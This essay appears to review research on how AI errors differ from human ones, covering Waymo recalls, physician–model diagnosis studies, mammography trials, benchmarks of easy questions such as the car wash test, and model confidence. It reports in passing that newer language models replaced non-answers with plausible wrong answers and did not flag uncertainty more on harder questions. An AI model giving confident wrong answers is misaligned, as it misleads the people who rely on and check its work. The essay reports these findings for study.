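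In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was much longer. NHTSA has kept the total number confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

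Other shared faults have appeared since. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. The next month, NHTSA warned in a recall notice that Waymo's cars might enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. Waymo had no fix ready for the second fault, so it restricted freeway driving in the meantime.

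An operator with central control can therefore take every copy out of a dangerous situation before anyone knows how to repair the fault, but it may choose not to. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and said it believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers.

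Language models are harder to repair in this way. Waymo's engineers could trace the fault to an interaction between two software functions, but a developer whose model gives a wrong dose may find no single rule to correct, and retraining the model can change its answers to other questions. If the developer has published the weights, users may keep running the old version.

### How job applicants can gain from a shared algorithm

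Even an uncorrected shared error may do less harm overall than it seems. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) compares a market in which all firms rank applicants with one algorithm to a market in which each firm makes its own ranking. In their model, applicants are better off on average with the shared algorithm.

This is because the number of jobs is fixed, but the number of offers each successful applicant gets can vary. Suppose two hospitals have 25 nursing posts each, and 100 equally good nurses apply to both. Half of the nurses prefer hospital A and half prefer hospital B. If the hospitals share a ranking, both make offers to the same top 50. Each of these nurses can choose between two offers, so all 50 get their first choice if their preferences are evenly split.

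If the hospitals rank the nurses independently, each has to make offers to about 29 nurses to fill its posts. About nine nurses are on both lists and can choose between the hospitals. About 41 others have only one offer, and for half of them it comes from the hospital they like less. Fifty nurses get jobs either way, but with separate rankings only about 29 get their first choice.

A shared ranking also reduces the advantage of applying to many places. With separate rankings, a nurse who applies to both hospitals has a 50% chance of getting a job, while one who applies to only one has a 29% chance. With a shared ranking, both have a 50% chance. This helps people who don't have the time or money to submit many applications.

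The hospitals lose nothing in this example because the nurses are equally good. When applicants differ in quality, Peng and Garg find that a shared algorithm selects weaker ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model also allows for this harm to employers. The applicants whom the algorithm underrates still lose out.

The gain also depends on how hiring works. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) notes that Peng and Garg assume a stable matching without specifying how the market reaches it. In a stable matching, no employer and applicant would both prefer each other to what they got. In the example, each hospital has to make 50 offers to fill its 25 posts. If each had time to interview only 25 nurses, both would interview the same 25, and half the posts would stay empty. With independent rankings, they would fill about 44 of the 50 posts.

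Peng and Garg's result applies where places are limited, as in hiring or college admissions, so that one person's rejection leaves room for someone else. Medical diagnosis has no such limit, so if every copy of a model misses the same kind of tumour, no other patient benefits.

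## The view that people and AI can correct each other because they err differently

The third view treats the difference between AI and human errors as an advantage. A checker can't correct a worker's mistakes if both fail on the same cases, so a person and an AI may make a better pair than two people or two AIs. For example, a doctor who reads the same scans as a model may catch a tumour that every copy of the model misses, as long as her own mistakes fall on other scans.

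Suppose a hospital has 100 scans, each of which either shows a tumour or doesn't. Its two doctors and its model each get 80 right, but they share errors to different degrees:

| Pair | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and model | 68 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Two doctors | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Two copies of the model | 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 |

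When the doctor is paired with the model, at least one of them is right on 92 scans, compared with 88 for the two doctors and 82 for the two copies. But the hospital gets 92 right answers only if it settles all 24 disagreements between the doctor and the model correctly, and a disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. Tossing a coin would settle half of them correctly and leave the hospital with 80 right answers, the same as before. If the second doctor settled three quarters of them correctly, the total would rise to 86.

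The view therefore holds only if people and AI fail on different cases and there is some way to tell who is right when they disagree.

### Mixed groups of physicians and language models

Zöller and colleagues found support for both claims in medical diagnosis. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases submitted by other doctors. Doctors had already produced 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. The models and the doctors worked separately.

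A program then combined the lists. It first matched every diagnosis to a standard medical code, so that two names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis got one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The program gave more weight to more accurate sources, with weights calculated from a separate fifth of the cases.

Four of the five models did better than the average physician, but adding one physician's list improved the results of all five. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians also helped more than adding another physician did.

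Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to physicians and models making different errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician listed it, usually first. The models also listed many of the diagnoses that physicians missed. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely than two models to name the same wrong disease.

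The medical vocabulary in the study contains more than 83,000 disorders, so different sources rarely give the same wrong diagnosis. A diagnosis they agree on is therefore probably right, and nobody has to settle the dispute. This doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, where any two wrong answers are the same.

The gains may be smaller in a clinic. The platform's editors may have favoured cases with teaching value, which would leave out many routine ones. Individual physicians missed the right diagnosis 49% of the time. Zöller and colleagues consider their result an upper bound on the likely benefit in practice.

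### Pairs that do worse than their better member

Most experiments on people working with AI have had less encouraging results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

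The result depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers had tested both situations with the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone at identifying birds in pictures and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

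These results don't contradict those of Zöller and colleagues, because the two studies combined human and AI answers differently. In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, whereas physicians in the diagnosis study never saw the models' answers.

Poor experimental design may also explain part of the loss. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a September 2026 reanalysis of the same experiments, reports that most of them never told participants whether their decisions had been right, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the experiments that gave feedback, although the evidence is tentative.

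### Separate judgment and sequential review

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two ways of combining answers. (Berger also worked on the diagnosis study.) They reused more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. In the sequential method, a person receives the AI's advice and then decides. In the separate method, a person and the AI each answer alone. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

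The separate method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The difference came from the third or so of cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed:

| Who is right when they disagree | Share of all cases | Right decisions after AI advice | Right decisions by a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The first person | 13% | 80% | 47% |

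People who received advice mostly stuck to their own first answer. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was more often right. A second person had no first answer to defend, so they sided with the AI more often, including in many cases where it was wrong. The 47% also shows that people and AI share some errors, because when the AI was wrong and one person was right, another person was slightly more likely to side with the AI.

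At these rates, people given advice would settle about 18 disagreements correctly in every 100 cases, and a second person would settle 21. Always following the AI would also settle 21 correctly. On average, the separate method was more accurate than giving people advice, but about as accurate as the AI alone. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Specialists can ignore good advice too. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment in which an AI read chest X-rays better than 78% of 227 radiologists. The radiologists did no better on average when they saw the AI's output, because they gave it too little weight.

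In other experiments, people have copied the AI too readily. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked online raters 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. Without help, groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always picked the right source would have scored 78%. People's errors correlated with models' errors at 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60.

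When raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet before choosing their own, their overall accuracy barely changed, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their errors had become more like the model's, which made them less useful as checkers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison can't prove that the assistance caused the drop. The raters may have copied more than the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets because they saw the model's suggestions before forming their own answers.

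Shi and colleagues also kept the judgments separate and had software choose between them, mostly by comparing how confident each source was. Across 260 versions, this method did on average 0.3 points worse than the better source alone. The raters and the model erred on different questions, but their confidence didn't indicate well enough which was right.

Trials with doctors suggest that the order of opinions is only part of the explanation. In one randomised trial, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92% (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a more structured approach with 70 clinicians. The AI gave its opinion before the clinician in one group and after the clinician in the other, then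 wrote a synthesis of the two opinions in both groups. Accuracy was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, against 75% for clinicians with their usual resources, so seeing the AI's opinion first did no obvious harm. However, neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of second opinions from language models.

### Mammography screening

The largest trial of people working with AI, MASAI, also used a form of sequential review and had good results. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the second group, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

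Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. They also had 44% less reading work. To see what screening had missed, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group.

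The rate was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.88 between the groups (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse than double reading, and it succeeded. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, and double reading found 73.8%. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

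Based on the detection rates, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers might have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether radiologists using AI did better than the better of the two working alone. Its result is compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' review, in which people using AI also did better than people alone. The trial also doesn't show how much of the gain came from radiologists and AI making different errors and how much came from the AI being good at finding cancer.

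An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, shows more clearly how radiologists' errors differ from AI's, because the radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Among more than 55,500 women, two radiologists found 250 cancers and AI alone found 246, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). One radiologist plus AI found 261, and two radiologists plus AI found 269. So the AI caught 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, and the radiologists caught 23 that the AI had missed.

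*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, reports that one radiologist plus AI had a small advantage over two radiologists: 4%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%. Moreover, adding a reader whose suspicion alone is enough to prompt a closer look can only increase the number of cancers found. It also leads to more false alarms to investigate, which the cancer counts don't include.

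### Whether the advantage lasts

As models improve, they leave fewer errors for people to correct. Even in the diagnosis study, adding physicians helped the best model least. The gap between models and physicians has since widened on some hard cases. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. At those rates, o3 would get 40 of every 100 cases wrong, and an internist would get only about six of those 40 right if their errors were independent.

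A formula in Berger and colleagues' paper implies a limit to the tie-breaking method. If two doctors are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, each doctor's odds of being right are 4 to 1. If their errors are independent and they agree with each other against the model, their combined odds are 16 to 1. Letting them overrule the model therefore improves accuracy only if the model is right less than about 94% of the time. For doctors who are right 90% of the time, the limit is nearly 99%. Shared errors lower the limit, which helps explain why the method merely matched AI systems that were right 77% of the time on average.

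A very accurate model also makes it harder to know when to object. Suppose a model is right on 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a doctor is right on 800, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 206 cases, and the doctor will be right on eight of them. Unless she can tell those eight from the other 198, she does best to accept the model's answer every time, but then she is no longer checking it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports signs of this in seven clinical case studies. It describes a "dominance trap" in which people correct the AI less when it is much stronger than they are, so the pair stops outperforming the AI alone.

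The benefit can shrink when people get better at the task, as well as when models improve. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy without assistance as they gained practice. The AI help that had raised their scores earlier then made no significant difference.

The advantage may last longest where people and AI have different information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that when their information overlaps less, a person and an AI together can outperform either alone over a wider range of AI ability. Campagner and colleagues discuss what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he always does, but a friend who knows he has just broken his leg can correct the prediction. A doctor may notice something during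 an examination that isn't recorded in the patient's file. Experiments with written cases can't measure this advantage, because the doctor and the model are given the same text.

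## Whether AI fails on cases that people find easy

The main evidence that AI fails on easy cases comes from a study by Zhou and colleagues, published in Nature in September 2024. They tested 32 language models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the research project BigScience. The newest date from 2023, so the results describe an earlier generation of AI.

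### The study of 32 models

The researchers gave the models five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling words, naming the largest city within a given distance of another city, answering multiple-choice science questions, and rearranging information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. They worded every question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers.

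To score difficulty, the researchers looked for features that make a question hard for people, such as the number of digits to carry in a sum. In their first human study, participants attempted some of the questions and estimated how many people would fail. The researchers used these estimates to convert each feature into a score from 0 to 100. The scores therefore reflect what people expect, and participants expected some people to fail even simple questions. For example, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35 because they thought about a third of people would get it wrong.

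The models' accuracy fell as questions got harder, so people's sense of difficulty helped predict where the models would fail. But the models were unreliable at almost every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and made little progress on easy ones. It was reliable only in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

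These results support the claim that AI makes errors on easy cases, but they contradict the idea that its errors are spread evenly, because error rates were higher on hard questions. Easy cases can still account for most of a model's errors if most of the work is easy. Suppose a housing office gives a model 900 plain renewals and 100 disputed applications, and it gets 5% of the renewals and 40% of the disputed applications wrong. A disputed application is eight times as likely to go wrong, but 45 of the 85 errors are on renewals. A supervisor who rechecks only the disputed applications will miss more than half of the errors.

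Zhou and colleagues also measured difficulty concordance, which is perfect when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Models trained to follow instructions scored lower than models without that training. However, a model's concordance can fall because it learned to solve some hard questions, even if it got no worse at any easy one.

### From non-answers to wrong answers

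The older models often gave no usable answer. As developers made models larger and trained them on human feedback, these avoidant answers became rarer and almost disappeared in GPT-4. Correct answers replaced some of them, and plausible wrong answers replaced others. For example, out of 100 questions, a model might go from 40 correct, 40 avoidant and 20 wrong answers to 60 correct, 5 avoidant and 35 wrong. It would be more accurate, but its users would have 15 more wrong answers to find.

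Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused this by penalising answers that hedge or look uncertain. But most of the older models' avoidant answers were stray text that didn't address the question, rather than signs of caution, whereas newer models more often said that they didn't know. Unlike a careful professional, though, the newer models didn't say so more often as questions got harder.

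In the second human study, participants judged whether a model's answer was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was accepting a wrong answer as correct. Participants seldom did this with easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check, but the researchers found few other groups of questions where it was rare. Futurism reports that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time. Most weren't experts, so a pharmacist checking a dose might do better. The study also didn't ask participants to check answers written by people, so it can't show whether AI errors are harder to spot than human ones.

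Zhou and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and models that use tools such as calculators. They later collected examples from newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. They report that o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They picked these examples to show that the problem persisted, so the examples can't show how common it was.

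### Newer models and human difficulty

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests reasoning models more closely, using actual human error rates instead of estimates. It gave models 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, for which there are statistics from hundreds of thousands of examinees. Most models did very badly without extended reasoning, but with it Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 93.2%.

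With extended reasoning, weaker models' error rates tracked human error rates more closely. The strongest models' error rates rose less steeply as questions got harder for people, and on the fitted trend they were lower than the examinees' at every level of difficulty. Human error rates explained 27% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy when the models did not use extended reasoning, and 18% when they did. So the strongest models' remaining errors were harder to predict from how difficult people found a question, but there were far fewer of them.

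This is good evidence against a large excess of errors on moderately easy questions. It is weaker evidence about the easiest ones, because Park and colleagues' "easy" group includes questions that up to half of examinees got wrong and leaves out the exam's simplest questions, which have no available error rates.

In another test, a reasoning model and people tended to fail on the same questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems that ask for the most likely explanation of something. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems that the model, DeepSeek-R1, got right, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models tested got wrong.

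How easy people find a task doesn't always predict how well AI will do it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies in which language models marked pupils' short answers, found that agreement between human markers on a question didn't predict how well the models would mark it. Disagreement between markers is only a rough measure of difficulty, since it may come from a vague marking scheme. Still, the finding gives a school little reason to trust a model with a question just because its teachers find it straightforward to mark.

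### Simple questions and the car wash

Researchers have also written questions meant to be easy for people and hard for models. One of the best-known sets, SimpleBench, has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that people average 83.7%. On earlier versions of the leaderboard, o1-preview scored 41.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

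The best models have therefore passed the human average, but they may still get wrong some questions that people find easy. The human average is rough because it comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, or about one human answer per question. That is too few to identify which questions people find easy, so the results can't show whether the models' remaining errors fall on them.

In February 2026, a single question became more famous than any of these sets. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich put the question to 53 models, ten times each, for the AI company Opper in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Five models always said "drive", and 33 never did.

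Only 71.5% of the 10,000 people who answered the same question said "drive", although Wunderlich describes the answer as something any human knows instinctively. Seven of the 53 models did better. Many of the people may have clicked without thinking, since they had two buttons and little reason to take care, but inattention also causes human errors at work.

Some models that used to fail now get the question right. Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave the answer "drive" in only four of Wunderlich's ten runs. It chose driving in a later vote held by Opper, but its explanation referred to the car wash test itself. A model can learn the answer to a famous question without getting better at similar ones.

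In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the underlying weakness with 100 pairs of less famous questions. One question in each pair has a hidden requirement that rules out the tempting answer, and in the other a small edit removes that requirement, such as replacing a couch with a lamp that a person can carry. Models that always give the cautious answer, such as "drive", without considering whether it is needed will get the second question wrong.

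| Who answered | Followed the requirement when it applied | Followed it when it didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

The best of the ten models did about as well as the raters, and the others did worse. All ten applied a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. But they had trouble with questions like the original, in which an object has to be at the destination. When that requirement applied, they got 73% right, and GPT-5.4 got 47%.

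The comparison makes people look somewhat better than they are, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed. This removed many questions that people would have got wrong. Other tests make models look worse than they are by selecting questions that models fail. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) selected 1,145 requests that had already fooled a model. The best of the 12 models they tested spotted the catch and refused to go ahead in only 54.8% of these requests.

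Some researchers don't test people at all. For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 questions intended to be trivially easy for people, and the best of eight models got 80.3% right. Without a human score, we can't tell how many of that model's errors were on questions that people find easy. Researchers can badly overestimate how well people will do, as the car wash result shows.

### A weakness that disappeared when researchers retested people

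A dispute about reading comprehension shows how much comparisons between people and AI depend on the figure used for human accuracy. In 2024, Dentella and colleagues reported that people understood short, simple statements better than language models did. People were right about 90% of the time. In one question, Cleo kisses Alice, Mary kisses both of them, and the reader has to say whether anyone kissed Mary (the expected answer is no).

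In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to 120 new participants. Those who could reread the statements while answering were right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw the question only after the statements had disappeared. The earlier figure of 90% included easy questions meant to check that participants were paying attention, such as whether a red door is red.

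Two of the models from the original study, GPT-4 and Falcon, did better than people who couldn't look back, though people who could look back did better than all the original models. The reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 made no mistakes on this supposed weakness of AI, while people still made some.

People and the weaker models also both made more errors on questions involving kissing, hugging or greeting, which are usually mutual. The scoring counted it as a mistake to assume that someone kissed Mary back, although that is a natural assumption.

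The original researchers had also misgraded some of the models' longer answers. Rakshit and colleagues had new participants judge 840 of the longer answers. In 191 cases, at least 80% of the judges accepted an answer that the original study had marked as wrong. They rejected 54 answers that it had marked as right.

Similar disputes have arisen over other tests. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the human score for one set of puzzles should be about 53%, not the 100% shown on the leaderboard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, was the second-best person's performance. A model could fall below that baseline and still do better than most people.

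### Visual tasks with a large gap

The clearest recent case of AI failing where people succeed is looking closely at pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sets 85 problems, such as following a tangled rope to its end or counting separate patches of grass in an aerial photograph. Three people took the whole test and scored between 94% and 98%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

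The three people answered the same questions as the models under the same scoring rules, and the gap between their scores and the models' is far too large to be explained by the small sample. Letting AI agents write and run their own image-analysis programs raised scores to between 24.7% and 50.6%, but the agents often failed to detect when their programs had misread a picture.

Zhang and colleagues designed the problems to require looking at a picture repeatedly, so the scores don't show how often models fail on ordinary pictures. But some professional work needs the same skill. One of the tasks, spotting differences between two wavy lines, resembles comparing two recordings of a patient's heartbeat. Even if a model does well on written medical questions, a hospital couldn't assume that it is good at this.

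### Why a model might fail an easy question

Zhou and colleagues suspect that models fail on easy questions because training favours hard material. Developers have added more difficult examples to their training data, and they want high benchmark scores, which a model can achieve without getting every easy question right. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

Spelling errors may arise because models receive text as tokens, so a short word may reach a model as a single unit instead of a row of letters. The model has to learn from its training data which letters the unit contains, while a person can see them. This could explain why o1-preview failed on "yummy". In one set of spelling puzzles, people found the words "loll" and "illicit" more than 80% of the time, while models found them 2% of the time, according to *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment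 in Large Language Models* (2025). Both words have double letters, but the study attributes such failures to broader limits in the models' capacity or training.

Tokens can't explain the car wash answers, which seem to come from a familiar kind of question where a short distance usually means that walking is best. Li and colleagues tested this on seven models by changing the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is close. Distance shouldn't matter for the car wash, because the car has to be there, but the two sets of answers changed with distance in much the same way. The models' answers favoured driving somewhat more when the car was needed, but six of the seven models still favoured walking for short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres.

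The models don't necessarily lack the relevant knowledge. Wu and colleagues found that, when asked separately, models misled by a trick could often state the fact they had missed. A lawyer who knows a deadline but forgets to check it makes a similar mistake.

Familiarity may also explain why a model can solve one puzzle and fail another that takes fewer moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a version of Claude that could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but not an 11-move river-crossing puzzle. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi only has to keep applying it.

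More reasoning can make a model fail on easier questions. On 11 of 204 exam questions that fewer than 60% of examinees got wrong, Park and colleagues found that the model Qwen3-VL-32B was usually right without extended reasoning and usually wrong with it. Long reasoning also isn't a reliable sign that a model will fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that as models reason more, the length of their reasoning increasingly tracks how hard people find a question rather than how likely the model is to get it wrong.

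If these explanations are right, AI errors on easy cases cluster in certain kinds of task, such as spelling, tracing lines in pictures, and answering questions that resemble a familiar one but have a different answer. The errors would seem random to a user who doesn't know which tasks these are.

### What would settle the question

The tests so far either leave out the easiest cases or use questions chosen because they are hard for models. A better test would take a random sample of real work, such as prescriptions from a pharmacy, and give current models and pharmacists the same cases, information and tools.

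One group of pharmacists would identify the easy cases, and a different group would answer them to measure the human error rate. If the same answers were used for both, the measured error rate would be too low, because any case the pharmacists got wrong would not count as easy. Several pharmacists would have to judge each case, and each model would have to answer it several times, because both people and models can get a case right once and wrong the next time.

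The test would also need to be large, because errors on easy cases should be rare. If a model made no errors on 3,000 easy prescriptions, the testers could be 95% confident that its error rate on such prescriptions was below about one in 1,000. If it made no errors on 100, they could rule out only rates above about 3%, and a 3% error rate would be far too high for a pharmacy.

The claim that AI fails where people succeed would hold for that work if the models made clearly more errors than the second group of pharmacists on the easy prescriptions, but not if they made no more errors, even if some of their mistakes looked strange.

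## Whether anyone can predict where an AI will fail

Errors on easy cases do much less harm if someone can predict which cases the model will get wrong. A pharmacy that knew its model confused two drugs with similar names could send those prescriptions to a pharmacist and let the model handle the rest. The prediction could come from a person who has seen the model's work, from the model's stated confidence, or from a separate program trained on the model's record.

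### What people infer from a few answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how well people can judge a language model from a small sample of its work, as they often judge a new colleague. They asked online participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

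For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't revise their estimate. A small language model trained on the judgments could still predict fairly well which pairs would change someone's mind, and it predicted more revisions after a wrong answer than after a right one. So people generalise in consistent ways, but a model's abilities may not match what they expect. Llama-2, for example, correctly tracked which position a footballer ended up in after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical question about another player.

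This mismatch can make a stronger model less reliable in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the weaker model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, so all the answers she gets are right. When she sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, she reasonably assumes that it can do all three. If she gives it 100 questions of each kind, 100 of its 300 answers are wrong, all of them on single-variable calculus.

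Vafa and his co-authors tested eight models for this effect, using a score that rises when people trust right answers and distrust wrong ones. When both counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When the score reflected a user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, but the highest score was only 0.392. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people distrust a model's wrong answers, so the small gap means that people were only slightly worse at foreseeing GPT-4's errors than those of much weaker models. The result is some evidence that stronger models were harder to predict, but better evidence that they were no easier.

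Participants had also seen only one answer from a model whose name they didn't know. Someone who has worked with a model for months might predict its errors better.

Carlini's *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023) is an online quiz that gives people more practice. Players see a question and its correct answer, then enter the probability that GPT-4 got it right. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened. Someone who always enters 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 per question. If a player enters 90%, the penalty is 0.11 if GPT-4 was right and 2.30 if it was wrong. Compared with entering 50%, one mistake at 90% cancels the gain from almost three successes. At the end, players see whether they were overconfident and how they compare with others.

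*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reports that people did only marginally better than guessing at predicting, in Carlini's quiz, whether GPT-4 would answer questions correctly. The quiz covers the launch version of GPT-4, and Carlini warns that newer models probably behave very differently.

### A model's confidence in its own answers

A model could make up for people's poor predictions by flagging which of its answers are most likely to be wrong. Suppose it answers ten questions, gets seven right, and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it matches its accuracy, but it doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers, so a supervisor with time to check three answers has to pick them at random.

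Now suppose the model assigns 99% confidence to its seven right answers and 95% to its three wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, since its average confidence is almost 98% and only 70% of its answers are right. But the supervisor can find all three errors by checking the answers with the lowest scores, and if she keeps records, she will learn to treat 95% as a warning. She can correct for poor calibration this way, but records would not help her choose which answers to check if all ten had the same score.

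A measure that combines calibration and discrimination can hide this difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model that always gives 70% scores 0.21, while the model whose stated confidence reveals every error scores 0.27. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, but they also report calibration and discrimination separately.

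Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its confidence when it had finished.

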